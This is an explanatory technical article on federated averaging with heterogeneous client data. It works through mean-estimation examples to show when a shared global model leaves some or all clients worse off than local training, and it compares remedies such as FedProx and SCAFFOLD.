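# When federated averaging serves none of its participants, and which objectives could protect them

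## Federated averaging, unlike data, and what counts as a satisfied client

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, such as phones, hospitals or banks, without any of them handing over its records in readable form. Researchers call these parties clients, and a central server coordinates them. In the standard method, federated averaging, each client trains on its own data and the server averages the results into one shared model, the global model. If the clients' data are similar, each client normally ends up with a better model than it could have trained alone. If the data differ strongly, the global model may suit no client, and some or all clients would do better with a local model, trained only on the client's own data.

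A model here is a formula that uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph or the first words of a message, into a prediction. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The loss depends on the data, so the same model can have a low loss at one hospital and a high loss at another.

### One round of training

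McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced federated averaging in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), designing it for phones. Each phone does a good deal of training between exchanges with the server. The more obvious approach, in which each phone computes a single correction to the model and reports back, takes a very large number of exchanges.

1. The server picks a random sample of clients and sends each of them the current global model.
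2. Each chosen client trains its copy by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of its examples, works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss on that batch, makes the change, and repeats, often for several passes through its data.
3. The clients send their altered weights back and keep their data.
4. The server averages the weights, and the result is the next global model.

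The average gives more say to clients with more data:

w(new) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

wₖ is the copy that client k sent back, nₖ is the number of examples client k holds, and n is the total number of examples across the clients in the round. Suppose a phone with 600 examples returns 0.40 for some weight and a phone with 200 examples returns 0.80. The new value is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.50.

Repeated over many rounds, this procedure tries to minimise the average objective,

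F(w) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Fₖ(w)

where Fₖ(w) is the mean loss of model w over client k's examples and the sum now runs over all clients. With these weights, F is simply the mean loss over every example in the federation. Some researchers prefer to count each client equally. Either way the procedure can miss the minimum of F, because copies that train for long on unlike data pull apart (client drift). That is a separate problem from whether F was worth minimising.

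A low average loss across clients guarantees little for any one of them. *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) measures each client by its excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the best achievable on its kind of data. If the weighted average of these excesses is A, we can conclude in general only that client k's excess is at most A · n/nₖ, where nₖ is the client's number of samples and n is the total. For a client with one per cent of the data, this bound is a hundred times the average.

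The first experiments did not test whether individual clients benefited. To test the method on unlike data, McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, by digit and divided it so that most of their 100 clients held only two different digits. With a tenth of the clients training in each round, the fastest run took 173 rounds to reach 99 per cent accuracy, compared with 18 rounds with the same settings when they shuffled the images first. They took this as strong evidence of robustness, and for the average objective it is. But they measured accuracy on a common test set of all ten digits. A client that holds only threes and eights has an easier problem, and a small local model that separates those two digits could well beat the global model on it.

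### Phones and institutions

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes two settings. In the cross-device setting, the clients are a million to ten billion phones or other devices, and the server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them for each round. A given phone will probably help train a given model only once, and five per cent or more of the selected devices drop out because their battery runs low or their connection fails. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are typically two to a hundred organisations, which are almost always available and can take part in every round.

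Google has since moved training for Gboard, its Android keyboard, from phones to servers. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system. Phones upload encrypted training examples once, and protected hardware on the server trains the models. That hardware can decrypt the examples only for programs that outsiders can inspect. The result is still a shared model for many people with different habits.

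A client's own judgment of the shared model matters more when the client is a hospital than when it is a phone. Phone owners can opt out, but few will compare the shared model with one of their own, and the server has little chance to follow any one phone over time. A hospital can make the comparison and has reason to. Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* that passive compliance is a fair assumption for phones but a poor one for institutions, which pay for computing, networking, legal compliance and infrastructure and will want something in return.

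### How clients' data differ

Data heterogeneity means any difference between the clients' data distributions. Avent and colleagues classify it by which part of the data changes from client to client.

Clients' inputs may differ even when the correct answer for each input is the same. People write the same word with different slants and stroke widths, for example, but agree on which word it is. The mix of correct answers, or labels, may also differ. Kangaroos, for instance, rarely appear in photographs taken outside Australia and zoos. The amount of data varies too, often enormously, since one keyboard user types all day and another sends one message a week. Clients may also have different correct answers for the same input. Two people will type different things after the same few words, so a next-word model that is right for one is wrong for the other.

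The last case is by far the hardest for a single model. If the right answer depends only on the input, one sufficiently flexible model could in principle serve every client, and the difficulty is finding it. If clients disagree about the answer for the same input, no single model can serve them all unless it also receives some information about whose input it is. *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (2026) includes an experiment in which two groups of clients hold images of the same ten digits. One group labels each image as odd or even, and the other labels it as below or above five. Averaging the two groups' models mixes answers to two different questions and satisfies neither group.

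Different label mixes can also make a client hard to satisfy. Avent and colleagues point to the extreme case in which each client has only ever seen one label. A good global model may be very difficult to train there, while a trivial local model that always predicts the client's one label is always right. Real data probably combine all these differences, though when the survey appeared most artificial test sets varied only the label mix.

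### Why a client joins

A client usually joins a federation because it has little data of its own. *Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) gives the example of a hospital that wants to know how effective a procedure is but has records only of its own patients. With five patients, the estimate depends heavily on which five happened to come in. Error from this kind of chance is called variance, and it shrinks as the sample grows, so combining estimates with other hospitals reduces it. But the other hospitals treat different patients, perhaps with a variant of the procedure, so the combined estimate stays somewhat off for this hospital however many records they all collect. That part of the error is called bias. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias.

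Donahue and Kleinberg quantify the tradeoff for the simplest problem, in which each client estimates the mean of its own distribution. In their example, each hospital's records vary around its true mean with variance 10, and the true means vary between hospitals with variance 1. Three hospitals of equal size either work alone or average their estimates.

| Records per hospital | Expected squared error alone | Expected squared error with the global model | Part due to variance | Part due to bias |
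|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

The bias is the same in both rows because it depends on how different the hospitals are, not on how much data they have. With 5 records each, federated averaging reduces the hospitals' variance by more than it adds in bias. With 25 records each, they have little variance to remove, and the global model doubles the error of all three. The break-even point is 10 records each, the ratio of the two variances. Chen and colleagues prove a broader version for a large class of well-behaved losses. Federated averaging achieves the best possible rate when heterogeneity is small relative to the noise in a typical client's own data, and training alone achieves it when heterogeneity is large. Their result ignores constant factors, so it doesn't show which is better in close cases.

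Hospitals may have another motive. *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Erraji, Perrot and Bellet, 2026) describes hospitals that want a model able to handle rare or unseen cases as well as their usual patients. Tests on a hospital's own past records will mostly miss that benefit because those records contain few such cases.

### Thresholds, satisfied clients and loss gaps

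A threshold is the highest loss a client will accept from the global model. Cho, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning*, write it ρₖ for client k and let each client choose its own. The natural choice, and the usual one, is the loss of the client's local model: a client that can do better alone has no reason to take the shared model. A client is satisfied if its loss under the model it receives is below its threshold. Here the relevant loss is fₖ(w), the expected loss of model w on fresh data from client k's distribution, as opposed to the loss Fₖ(w) on the examples the client happens to hold. The satisfied share, which Cho and colleagues call global model appeal, or GM-Appeal, is the fraction of the K clients that the global model satisfies:

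satisfied share(w) = (1/K) · Σₖ 1[fₖ(w) < ρₖ]

The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Because the inequality is strict, a client that does equally well either way counts as unsatisfied. Cho and colleagues base a training method, MaxFL, on this count.

Whether a client counts as satisfied depends a lot on how much it trained alone before setting its threshold. In the experiments of the 2022 version of their paper, Cho and colleagues set the threshold at the training loss each client reached after 100 steps of solo training, and longer training might well have made it stricter. Yashwanth and colleagues use a moving threshold. In each round, a client compares the global model with its own latest copy on held-out data, and sends an update only if the global model is more accurate. That copy may have started from an earlier global model, so a client can reject the new one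 and still be better off than if it had never joined.

Erraji and colleagues measure the size of the difference with the loss gap, rₖ(w) = Lₖ(w) − Lₖ*, which is client k's loss under the global model minus the lowest loss that any model of the same type could reach on that client's data. The gap can never be negative on the client's training examples, because Lₖ* is by definition the minimum there, so they compute the gaps on held-out data. A local model that has overfitted a small sample can do worse on new examples than the global model, which makes the gap negative. A negative gap means that the client gains by joining. When the threshold is the loss of the best local model, a client is satisfied exactly when its loss gap is negative.

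### Realised loss and expected loss

There are two ways to apply these definitions, and they can give quite different answers. Cho and colleagues check which clients have lower loss under the global model after the clients have drawn their data and the models have been trained. In their theory, they then average these yes-or-no results over all the data sets the clients might have drawn. Donahue and Kleinberg average the losses first, then check whether a client that has not yet seen any data should expect to gain.

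For the three hospitals with 5 records each, averaging lowers expected error from 2.00 to 1.33, so by expected loss all three are satisfied. But if the records and the hospitals' true means are normally distributed, a given hospital gains in only about 57 per cent of individual draws of the data. Its global error G is smaller in size than its local error E exactly when G − E and G + E have opposite signs, and with these variances those two quantities have a correlation of about −0.22. In the other 43 per cent of draws, the hospital's few records happened to give a good estimate and averaging made it worse. With 25 records each, every hospital should expect to lose by joining, yet a given hospital still gains in about 39 per cent of draws.

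Expected loss is the better guide when a client must decide in advance whether to join, though its satisfaction with the result depends more on realised loss. Neither is easy for the client to observe. It has to estimate its realised loss from held-out records, and the clients with the most to gain from joining have the fewest records to hold out. Donahue and Kleinberg also average over the hospitals' true means, treating each hospital as a random member of the population, and they warn that an unusual client may fare much worse than this average. For example, if one of the 5-record hospitals has a true mean two units from the mean the other two share, its expected error is about 2.44 under the global model and 2.00 alone.

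### Counting clients and measuring losses

The satisfied share measures what fraction of clients benefit, but not how much each client gains or loses. In another of Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, two hospitals have 5 records each and a third has 25. If all three use the global model, each small hospital's expected error falls from 2.00 to 1.55, and the large hospital's rises from 0.40 to 0.41. By expected loss, the satisfied share is two thirds, and it would still be two thirds if the large hospital's error had risen to 4.

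Cho and colleagues chose the count because they want to know how many clients are likely to stay. They mention an alternative that adds up the margins by which satisfied clients beat their thresholds, Σₖ max(ρₖ − fₖ(w), 0). That sum reflects the size of the gains, but an unsatisfied client contributes zero however far it misses its threshold.

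## How an average can fail every client: mean estimation worked through

Estimating a mean is about the simplest problem in which federated averaging can leave every client worse off, and a few lines of algebra give all the errors exactly. Suppose two hospitals each want to know the average effect of a treatment on their own patients. The true average is θ1 at one and θ2 at the other. Each hospital has N records, which vary around its true average with variance ν². The model is a single number, w, and its loss for client k is the squared error, (w − θk)². Cho and colleagues use this set-up to show how fast the share of satisfied clients falls as clients diverge.

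### Expected error, alone and averaged

Working alone, client 1 uses the mean of its own records, θ̂1. Call its error a, so that θ̂1 = θ1 + a, and call client 2's error b. Over repeated draws of the data both errors average zero, and both have variance

γ² = ν²/N

This is also each client's expected squared error alone.

Federated averaging instead minimises the average loss over both sets of records. When the two clients have equal amounts of data, the minimum is the midpoint of their estimates, w = (θ̂1 + θ̂2)/2. The two loss curves have the same shape, so the procedure reaches this point exactly, and client drift does not affect the results below.

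Write Δ = θ2 − θ1 for the gap between the true means. Client 1's miss under the global model is

w − θ1 = (a + b + Δ)/2

Squaring this and averaging over draws removes the cross terms, because a and b are independent and centred on zero. That leaves (γ² + γ² + Δ²)/4. Now let γ_G be half the distance between the means, so that Δ² = 4γ_G². Then

expected squared error under the global model = γ²/2 + γ_G²

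Client 2's error is (a + b − Δ)/2, which has the same expected square. For both clients, averaging halves the variance and adds a squared bias of γ_G². Both therefore gain if γ_G² is below γ²/2 and lose if it is above.

The result above does not require normal distributions. *Optimal Model Averaging* (Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general formula for any two distributions with finite means and variances. If a client gives weight α to another party's estimate and 1 − α to its own, its expected squared error is (1 − α)²e₀ + α²e₁, where e₀ is the error of its own estimate and e₁ is the error it would have if it used only the other estimate. Here e₀ = γ² and e₁ = γ² + 4γ_G², and setting α to one half gives the result above. The paper also shows that some positive weight on the other estimate always helps, which bears on the case for separate models, but federated averaging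 fixes the weight at one half even when that is too much.

The clients need not hold equal amounts of data for their fates to coincide. If they hold n₁ and n₂ records and the server weights them accordingly, the same algebra shows that client 1 loses when

Δ² > ν²/n₁ + ν²/n₂

The condition for client 2 is identical, so averaging hurts either both clients or neither. Take ν = 1 and means 0.5 apart, with 100 records at one client and 10 at the other. Averaging raises the larger client's expected error from 0.010 to 0.011 and the smaller client's from 0.100 to 0.216. The client with less data loses much more.

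The right-hand side of that condition is the variance of the difference between the two local estimates, so averaging starts to hurt as soon as the true gap exceeds one standard error of the observed gap. If the errors are normal, a conventional significance test at the five per cent level would detect a gap of that size only about 17 per cent of the time. Two hospitals could compare their estimates, find no significant difference, average them, and both be worse off in expectation.

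### Why more records make averaging a worse choice

Solving for N gives a break-even point of 2ν²/Δ² records per client. With ν = 1 and means 0.5 apart, that is 8 records.

| Records per client | Expected squared error alone | Expected squared error with the global model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.313 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0675 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.063 |

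The global model's error falls as the clients collect data, but never below γ_G² = 0.0625, while a local model's error goes to zero. At 100 records the global model's error is nearly seven times that of a local model, and at 1,000 it is 63 times as large. Collecting more data, the usual remedy for a poor model, reduces only the variance here, and it does so for the local models too.

If the gap between the means halves, the break-even point quadruples to 32 records. So with enough data, averaging is a mistake even when clients differ only slightly. If clients' true means vary with variance σ², the expected squared gap between two of them is 2σ², and the break-even point becomes ν²/σ². Donahue and Kleinberg's break-even of 10 records in the earlier hospital example follows from the same rule.

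The failure comes partly from averaging and partly from using a single model for both clients. For any number w, the squared distances to θ1 and θ2 add up to at least 2γ_G². If γ_G² exceeds γ², at least one client must therefore do worse than it would alone. In the example this happens above 16 records. Between 8 and 16 records, the only obstacle is that the server doesn't know the true midpoint. If it did, it could give both clients an error of 0.0625.

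### Judging by realised loss

Cho and colleagues judge by realised loss, so client k's threshold in this set-up is (θ̂k − θk)², the squared miss of its local model. Assuming normal data, they prove that the expected satisfied share under federated averaging is at most

2·exp(−γ_G²/(5γ²))

The proof takes client 1's side, with θ2 the larger mean, and goes as follows.

1. Let D = (θ̂2 − θ̂1)/2, the distance that averaging moves client 1 away from its own estimate. The global model's miss is then a + D, and client 1 is satisfied if (a + D)² < a², which is the same as D² + 2aD < 0.
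2. If D is positive, dividing by D leaves D + 2a < 0. In other words, client 1's own estimate must have been too low by more than half the distance that averaging moves it.
3. If D is zero or negative, the two estimates came out in the wrong order, with θ̂2 no larger than θ̂1. The proof simply allows that client 1 might be satisfied whenever this happens.
4. So the chance that client 1 is satisfied is at most P(D + 2a < 0) + P(D ≤ 0).
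5. D + 2a is normal with mean γ_G and variance 5γ²/2. The difference θ̂2 − θ̂1, which has the same sign as D, is normal with mean 2γ_G and variance 2γ².
6. A normal variable with positive mean m and variance s² falls below zero with probability at most exp(−m²/(2s²)), a standard result called a Chernoff bound. The two probabilities are therefore at most exp(−γ_G²/(5γ²)) and exp(−γ_G²/γ²). The latter is the smaller, so replacing it with the former gives the stated bound.

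The same argument covers client 2, and the expected satisfied share is the average of the two clients' chances.

A bound of this kind is useful for its shape, and the actual numbers can be far lower. The exact probability is not hard to get. Client 1 is satisfied when (a + b + Δ)²/4 < a², and moving everything to one side and factoring turns this into

(b − a + Δ)(3a + b + Δ) < 0

Both factors are normal with mean Δ. Their variances are 2γ² and 10γ², and their correlation is −2/√20, or about −0.45. The chance of satisfaction is the chance that they have opposite signs, and it depends only on the ratio γ_G/γ. The record counts below again assume ν = 1 and means 0.5 apart.

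| Records per client | γ_G/γ | Exact chance that a client is satisfied | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, equal means | 0 | 0.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 1.81 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.64 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.057 | 0.57 |
| 256 | 4 | 0.006 | 0.08 |

Even clients with identical distributions are satisfied only 65 per cent of the time. At the break-even point for expected error, each client has a 45 per cent chance of being satisfied, so the two criteria roughly agree there. By 100 records, that chance has fallen below 6 per cent. The chance that at least one of the two clients is satisfied is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the global model fails both in at least 88 per cent of draws.

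The bound is uninformative until γ_G reaches about 1.86γ, because it exceeds 1 below that point. In the example, γ_G reaches this value at 56 records per client, although both clients can expect to lose from the ninth record on. Most of the slack comes from step 6. At γ_G = 2γ, the true value of P(D + 2a < 0) is about 0.10, while the Chernoff bound gives 0.45. The final replacement then raises the other term from 0.02 to 0.45. A slightly sharper tail inequality for the normal distribution, with a factor of one half in front, would halve the bound.

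The rate of decline, however, is right. When the clients are far apart, b − a + Δ is almost never negative, so nearly all the remaining chance comes from 3a + b + Δ falling below zero. If client 2's estimate is accurate, client 1's estimate must miss by more than a third of the gap, in the direction away from client 2. With client 2's error included, 3a + b + Δ has mean 2γ_G and variance 10γ², so its probability of falling below zero shrinks like exp(−γ_G²/(5γ²)), with the same 5 in the exponent. Cho and colleagues also simulated the problem 10,000 times at each level of heterogeneity and saw the same exponential decline for the standard average. Their own method, MaxFL, avoids this decline by moving the global model close to one client's estimate when the two estimates are far apart.

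### More than two clients

With M clients of N records each, let θ̄ be the average of their true means. The global model is centred on θ̄ and has variance γ²/M, so client k's expected squared error is (θk − θ̄)² + γ²/M. Client k therefore loses when

(θk − θ̄)² > γ²(1 − 1/M)

For two clients the right-hand side is γ²/2, as before. If all the means coincide, every client's error falls by a factor of M. *Linear Speedup in Personalized Collaborative Learning* (2021) treats this as the best case for any collaboration, since the other clients' data remove variance and add no bias. If the clients hold different amounts of data, θ̄ becomes the weighted mean, and client k loses when its squared distance from θ̄ exceeds ν²/nk − ν²/n, where n is the total. A client with many records pulls θ̄ towards itself and so is closer to it, but has less to gain from averaging.

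Two equal clients are always equally far from their average, so they succeed or fail together, but three equal clients can differ. Suppose the true means are 0, 0.5 and 1, with ν = 1 and 100 records each. The outer clients' expected error rises from 0.010 to 0.253. The middle client's falls from 0.010 to 0.003 because the average is centred on its true mean, and extra data will not change that. The satisfied share by expected loss is one third.

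The average fails every client only if even the client nearest to θ̄ is further from it than γ√(1 − 1/M). With enough data this nearly always happens, because γ shrinks towards zero and a client's mean is unlikely to equal θ̄ exactly. But it can take a lot of data. If the middle client's mean in the example is 0.55, the outer two clients lose from the third record on, while the middle one keeps gaining until 600 records. Cho and colleagues describe three clients with quite different means as a case in which nobody benefits from collaborating. That is true in the limit of large samples, but at realistic sample sizes it depends on how close the middle client's mean is to θ̄.

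In a large federation, some clients' means will usually be close to the overall average. Suppose the clients' means follow a normal distribution with variance σ². If σ² equals γ², the average gain across clients is zero, but 68 per cent of clients gain and 32 per cent lose. The losers lose more on average than the gainers gain. Even when the spread of the means, σ, is ten times the noise γ, about 8 per cent of clients gain.

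Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, simulate a federation of this kind. They mainly study clients that send corrupted updates, but I leave those out here. Their basic configuration has 500 honest clients with 20 records each, and the records have a standard deviation of 15, so γ² = 11.25. If the clients' means have a standard deviation of 2, the condition above implies that about 9 per cent of clients lose by averaging. At 4, the highest value they tried, about 40 per cent do. So averaging can benefit most clients, and clients on average, while a substantial minority would be better off alone.

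### One outlier and two similar clients

The opposite can happen in a small federation, where one unusual client can ruin the average for clients that would benefit from working together. Suppose clients 1 and 2 both have true mean 0 and client 3 has true mean x. The average of the means is x/3, which is x/3 away from clients 1 and 2 and 2x/3 away from client 3. Client 3 loses under plain averaging when x² > 1.5γ², and all three clients lose when x² > 6γ².

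With ν = 1 and x = 0.5, averaging hurts the outlier once each client has at least 7 records, and the other two clients once each has at least 25. The expected errors at 100 records per client are as follows.

| Arrangement | Clients 1 and 2 | Client 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Clients 1 and 2 average, client 3 alone | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| All three average | 0.031 | 0.114 |

Clients 1 and 2 would halve their error by working as a pair, but including the outlier triples it. The pair is equivalent to one client with 2N records, so the two-client rule for unequal sizes applies, and the pair and the outlier start to harm each other at the same threshold, x² = 1.5γ². With 7 to 24 records each, clients 1 and 2 still do better in the three-client federation than alone, but they would do better still as a pair. Cho and colleagues illustrate the same configuration. In their example,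 the plain average satisfies none of the three clients, while MaxFL returns the average of the two similar ones.

An outlier harms the other clients less in a larger group. With M − 1 similar clients and one outlier at distance x, the average moves by only x/M, and the similar clients lose only if x² > M(M − 1)γ². That requires a distance of about 9.5γ with ten clients and about 100γ with a hundred. The outlier itself loses once x exceeds roughly γ, however many others there are, so in a large federation the outlier usually loses while the other clients gain.

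With three clients, the server could fix the problem by leaving out the outlier, but it has to know which client that is. *Computationally Efficient Laplacian CL-colME* (2026) studies how to identify similar clients without a central server. Each participant wants to estimate its own mean, and participants with the same mean could pool their data without bias. But nobody knows how many such groups exist or who belongs to which, so the participants have to work this out from noisy observations as they arrive. At 25 records, when averaging first hurts all three clients in the example, a significance test comparing client 1 with client 3 would find the difference only about four times in ten, so averaging will have been harmful for a while by the time the data make the outlier obvious.

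### Many dimensions

The middle client escapes largely because the model has only one weight, and real models have many. Suppose each client estimates d quantities at once, so that θk is a list of d numbers, the loss is the sum of the squared errors, and γ² is the total noise over all d. The M-client condition keeps its form, with straight-line distance in place of the difference. The error bound of Allouah and colleagues covers this case. With no attackers, it is exactly three times the true error for both local training and full averaging, so it overstates the errors but gives the correct break-even point.

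The number of dimensions affects how much clients' distances from the centre vary. On a line, many clients will be close to the centre, but in many dimensions a client would have to be close in almost every coordinate, which is very unlikely. If clients differ independently and to a similar degree in each coordinate, their squared distances from the centre are sums of many small contributions, so they are all about the same. The table shows the share of clients that gain by averaging when the average squared distance is 20 per cent below or above the break-even value, for normally distributed means.

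| Dimensions | Share gaining, 20 per cent below break-even | Share gaining, 20 per cent above break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 64% |
| 10 | 75% | 40% |
| 100 | 95% | 11% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

In one dimension, crossing the break-even point barely changes how many clients gain. In a thousand dimensions, nearly every client gains just below that point and nearly every client loses just above it, so an average that serves none of its participants is an ordinary outcome under these assumptions.

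Realised loss also moves closer to expected loss as dimensions are added, because lucky errors in some coordinates offset unlucky ones in others. In the two-client problem with γ_G = γ, a client has a 33 per cent chance of being satisfied in one dimension. With the gap spread evenly across a hundred dimensions, the chance is under 1 per cent. *A Large-Dimensional Analysis of Least-Squares Federated Learning via Generalized Total Variation Minimization* (2026) proves a related result for linear regression: as the problem grows, each client's test error settles on a fixed value that no longer depends on the random draw. Unlike plain averaging, the method it studies gives clients separate models and pulls connected clients' models towards each other, and the fixed value can differ between clients. The theorem supports the claim that chance matters less in large problems. The claim that clients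 are satisfied or dissatisfied together also requires assuming that they are all about equally unusual.

That assumption can easily fail. If clients differ in only a handful of directions, the distances vary about as much as they would in a space with only that many dimensions, and some clients will again be near the centre. Such clients also gain more from averaging, because it reduces the noise in every weight they share. Suppose two clients estimate 100 quantities, each with ν = 1, and differ by 0.5 in just one of them. The break-even point moves from 8 records to 800. *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (Su, Xu and Yang, 2021) finds the same dependence for a much richer class of models. It defines a client's federation gain by comparing the client's error before and after joining, and derives a threshold on heterogeneity that depends on the model's dimension and how much data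 the client has. In its experiments the gain is large for clients with little data and moderate heterogeneity.

The same basic tradeoff holds well beyond mean estimation, though the exact constants change. For the smooth, bowl-shaped losses that Chen and colleagues study, the error guarantee for federated averaging is a term that shrinks with the total number of records plus a squared distance between the clients' best models. These correspond to γ²/M and (θk − θ̄)². The guarantee for local training shrinks only with the client's own records. These guarantees underlie their result that averaging is best when heterogeneity is small and training alone is best when it is large. *Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints* (2026) reaches a similar condition for models that feed into an optimisation problem, where clients may differ in their costs and constraints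 as well as their data. Under that condition, a client should join if the statistical benefit of the pooled data exceeds a penalty for the distance between its objective and the mixture's. But the condition compares two upper limits on the error, and either may be loose, so a client that meets it could still do worse by joining than by training alone. In mean estimation the expected errors themselves are known, so a client that fails the test can expect to do worse by joining.

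## The case for keeping the average objective

Minimising the average objective produces the single model with the lowest total loss across the federation. Any change to that model that lowers the loss for some clients raises it for the others by at least as much in total. This is a good reason to keep the average objective if every prediction counts equally, whoever receives it.

Averaging can also produce the best model available to a client that took no part in training, even when it serves none of the participants. In the first example, three hospitals with 25 records each all do worse with the global model than alone. A fourth hospital with no records would have an expected squared error of 1.47 with the global model and 2.40 with any one of the others' local models. It would need seven records of its own before it could expect to do better alone than with the global model.

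The average objective is also easy to run because it needs no thresholds. Setting a threshold requires each client to train a local model and test it on held-out data, and a client could misreport the result. With the average objective, the server needs only the sum of the clients' updates, so the method is compatible with secure aggregation, a set of cryptographic protocols that reveal only that sum.

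### Client drift and objective mismatch

Some complaints about federated averaging concern how it trains rather than the objective it minimises. Client drift, for example, occurs when many local steps pull the result away from the minimiser of the average objective. This is a different problem from objective mismatch, in which the minimiser itself suits none of the clients.

Suppose client 1's loss is w² and client 2's is 4(w − 1)², so client 1 wants w = 0 and client 2 wants w = 1. Client 2's loss is four times as steep, so the average loss is lowest at w = 0.80. Each client takes local gradient steps on its own loss with a learning rate of 0.05. With one step per round, federated averaging settles at 0.80. With ten, each client moves most of the way to its own optimum before the server averages, and the result settles at 0.60. With fifty, it settles at 0.50, the midpoint of the two optima,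 and client 2's steeper loss has almost no effect on the result.

| Training method | Final w | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging, 1 local step | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Federated averaging, 10 local steps | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Federated averaging, 50 local steps | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| FedProx, μ = 10 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
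| SCAFFOLD | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Each client alone | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) prove that drift slows federated averaging even if every client takes part in every round and uses all its data for each step. The usual defence is to take smaller steps, which also slows training.

FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, introduced, holds the clients on a leash. Each client minimises its own loss plus a penalty for moving away from the global model it received:

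Fₖ(w) + (μ/2)·‖w − w(received)‖²

FedProx with μ = 0 and the same local training is federated averaging. The table's FedProx row assumes that each client fully minimises the penalised loss. Raising μ to 100 changes the result to 0.79, but the model covers only about 5 per cent of the remaining distance in each round, compared with 31 per cent at μ = 10. FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow devices, which federated averaging usually drops. Li and colleagues report that FedProx raised test accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points in their highly heterogeneous settings.

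SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each local step. Client k keeps a term cₖ, an estimate of its own gradient, and the server keeps the average of these terms, c. The client follows gₖ − cₖ + c instead of its own gradient gₖ. At w = 0.80, client 1's gradient is 1.6 and client 2's is −1.6. Once c₁ and c₂ reach these values, both corrected gradients are zero at 0.80, so both clients stop there however many local steps they take. A later analysis, *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025), also describes the ideal correction as the one that makes all clients converge to the same optimum. Clients have to store cₖ between rounds and send twice as much data, so SCAFFOLD suits hospitals better than phones that train only once.

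SCAFFOLD removes all the drift in the example, but both clients would still be better off alone. Client 1 even does worse than under plain averaging with fifty local steps, because the drift happened to favour it. The failure in mean estimation came entirely from objective mismatch, with no drift. Hanzely and Richtárik (2020) make a similar distinction in *Federated Learning of a Mixture of Global and Local Models*. They say that heterogeneity makes training harder, but can also leave the global model so far from one user's habits that it is virtually useless to that user. Better training can't fix the second problem.

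### Models that can use the input

Mean estimation may exaggerate objective mismatch, because it fits a single number that cannot depend on inputs such as a patient's age. Suppose a treatment has no effect on patients under 65 and an effect of 1 on older patients. Older patients make up a quarter of one hospital's patients and three quarters of the other's, so the average effects are 0.25 and 0.75. This is the same gap of 0.5 as in the earlier example, where averaging raised each client's expected error from 0.010 to 0.0675 with 100 records per client. But a single model that takes age as an input could fit both hospitals.

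Suppose the global model now has two weights, one for each age group, and the true effects are the same at both hospitals. Together the hospitals have 100 records for each group, and each can recover its own average by weighting the two effects by its own age mix. If the records match those mixes exactly, the expected error is 0.00625, so both hospitals gain. Drift does little harm because both hospitals' estimates scatter around the same true values. Even if each hospital trains to completion before the server averages, the error is 0.0083, which is still better than working alone.

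Wang, Das and colleagues (2022), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, develop this idea for linear models with any number of weights. Clients have different inputs, but their answers all come from the same true weights, with noise added. Each client has few records, so its own best weights differ from the true ones, and the clients' gradients can be arbitrarily far apart. By standard theory, which measures heterogeneity by the distance between gradients, training should therefore be slow. But the noise is independent across clients and cancels in the average. Wang and colleagues prove that, with full-batch local steps and a suitable step size, federated averaging reaches the true weights at an exponential rate as the number of clients grows, and that more local steps speed it up.

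Wang and colleagues propose a different measure, the average drift at optimum. Every client starts at the minimiser of the average objective and takes its local steps, and the measure is the average of their movements. If the movements cancel, heterogeneity doesn't slow convergence, however far each client moves. They don't cancel in the two-client example above, where ten local steps from 0.80 move client 1 down by 0.52 and client 2 up by 0.20. On two standard data sets with real users, handwritten characters (FEMNIST) and next-word prediction on Stack Overflow posts, Wang and colleagues found an average drift close to zero, even as they increased the number of local steps. At some points during training on FEMNIST, the quantity that older theory relies on was about ten times the one that affects convergence.

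A small average drift explains why SCAFFOLD and plain averaging often perform about equally on realistic data, as Wang and colleagues note, but it doesn't mean that clients benefit. When clients' loss curves have the same shape, as in mean estimation, the average drift is exactly zero, however far apart their optima are. Federated averaging then converges directly to a minimiser that may suit no client. Wang and colleagues suggest that federated averaging is a reasonable way to train one model for all clients when the drift is small, and recommend separate models when it is very large. But separate models can also be the better choice when the drift is zero, as in mean estimation.

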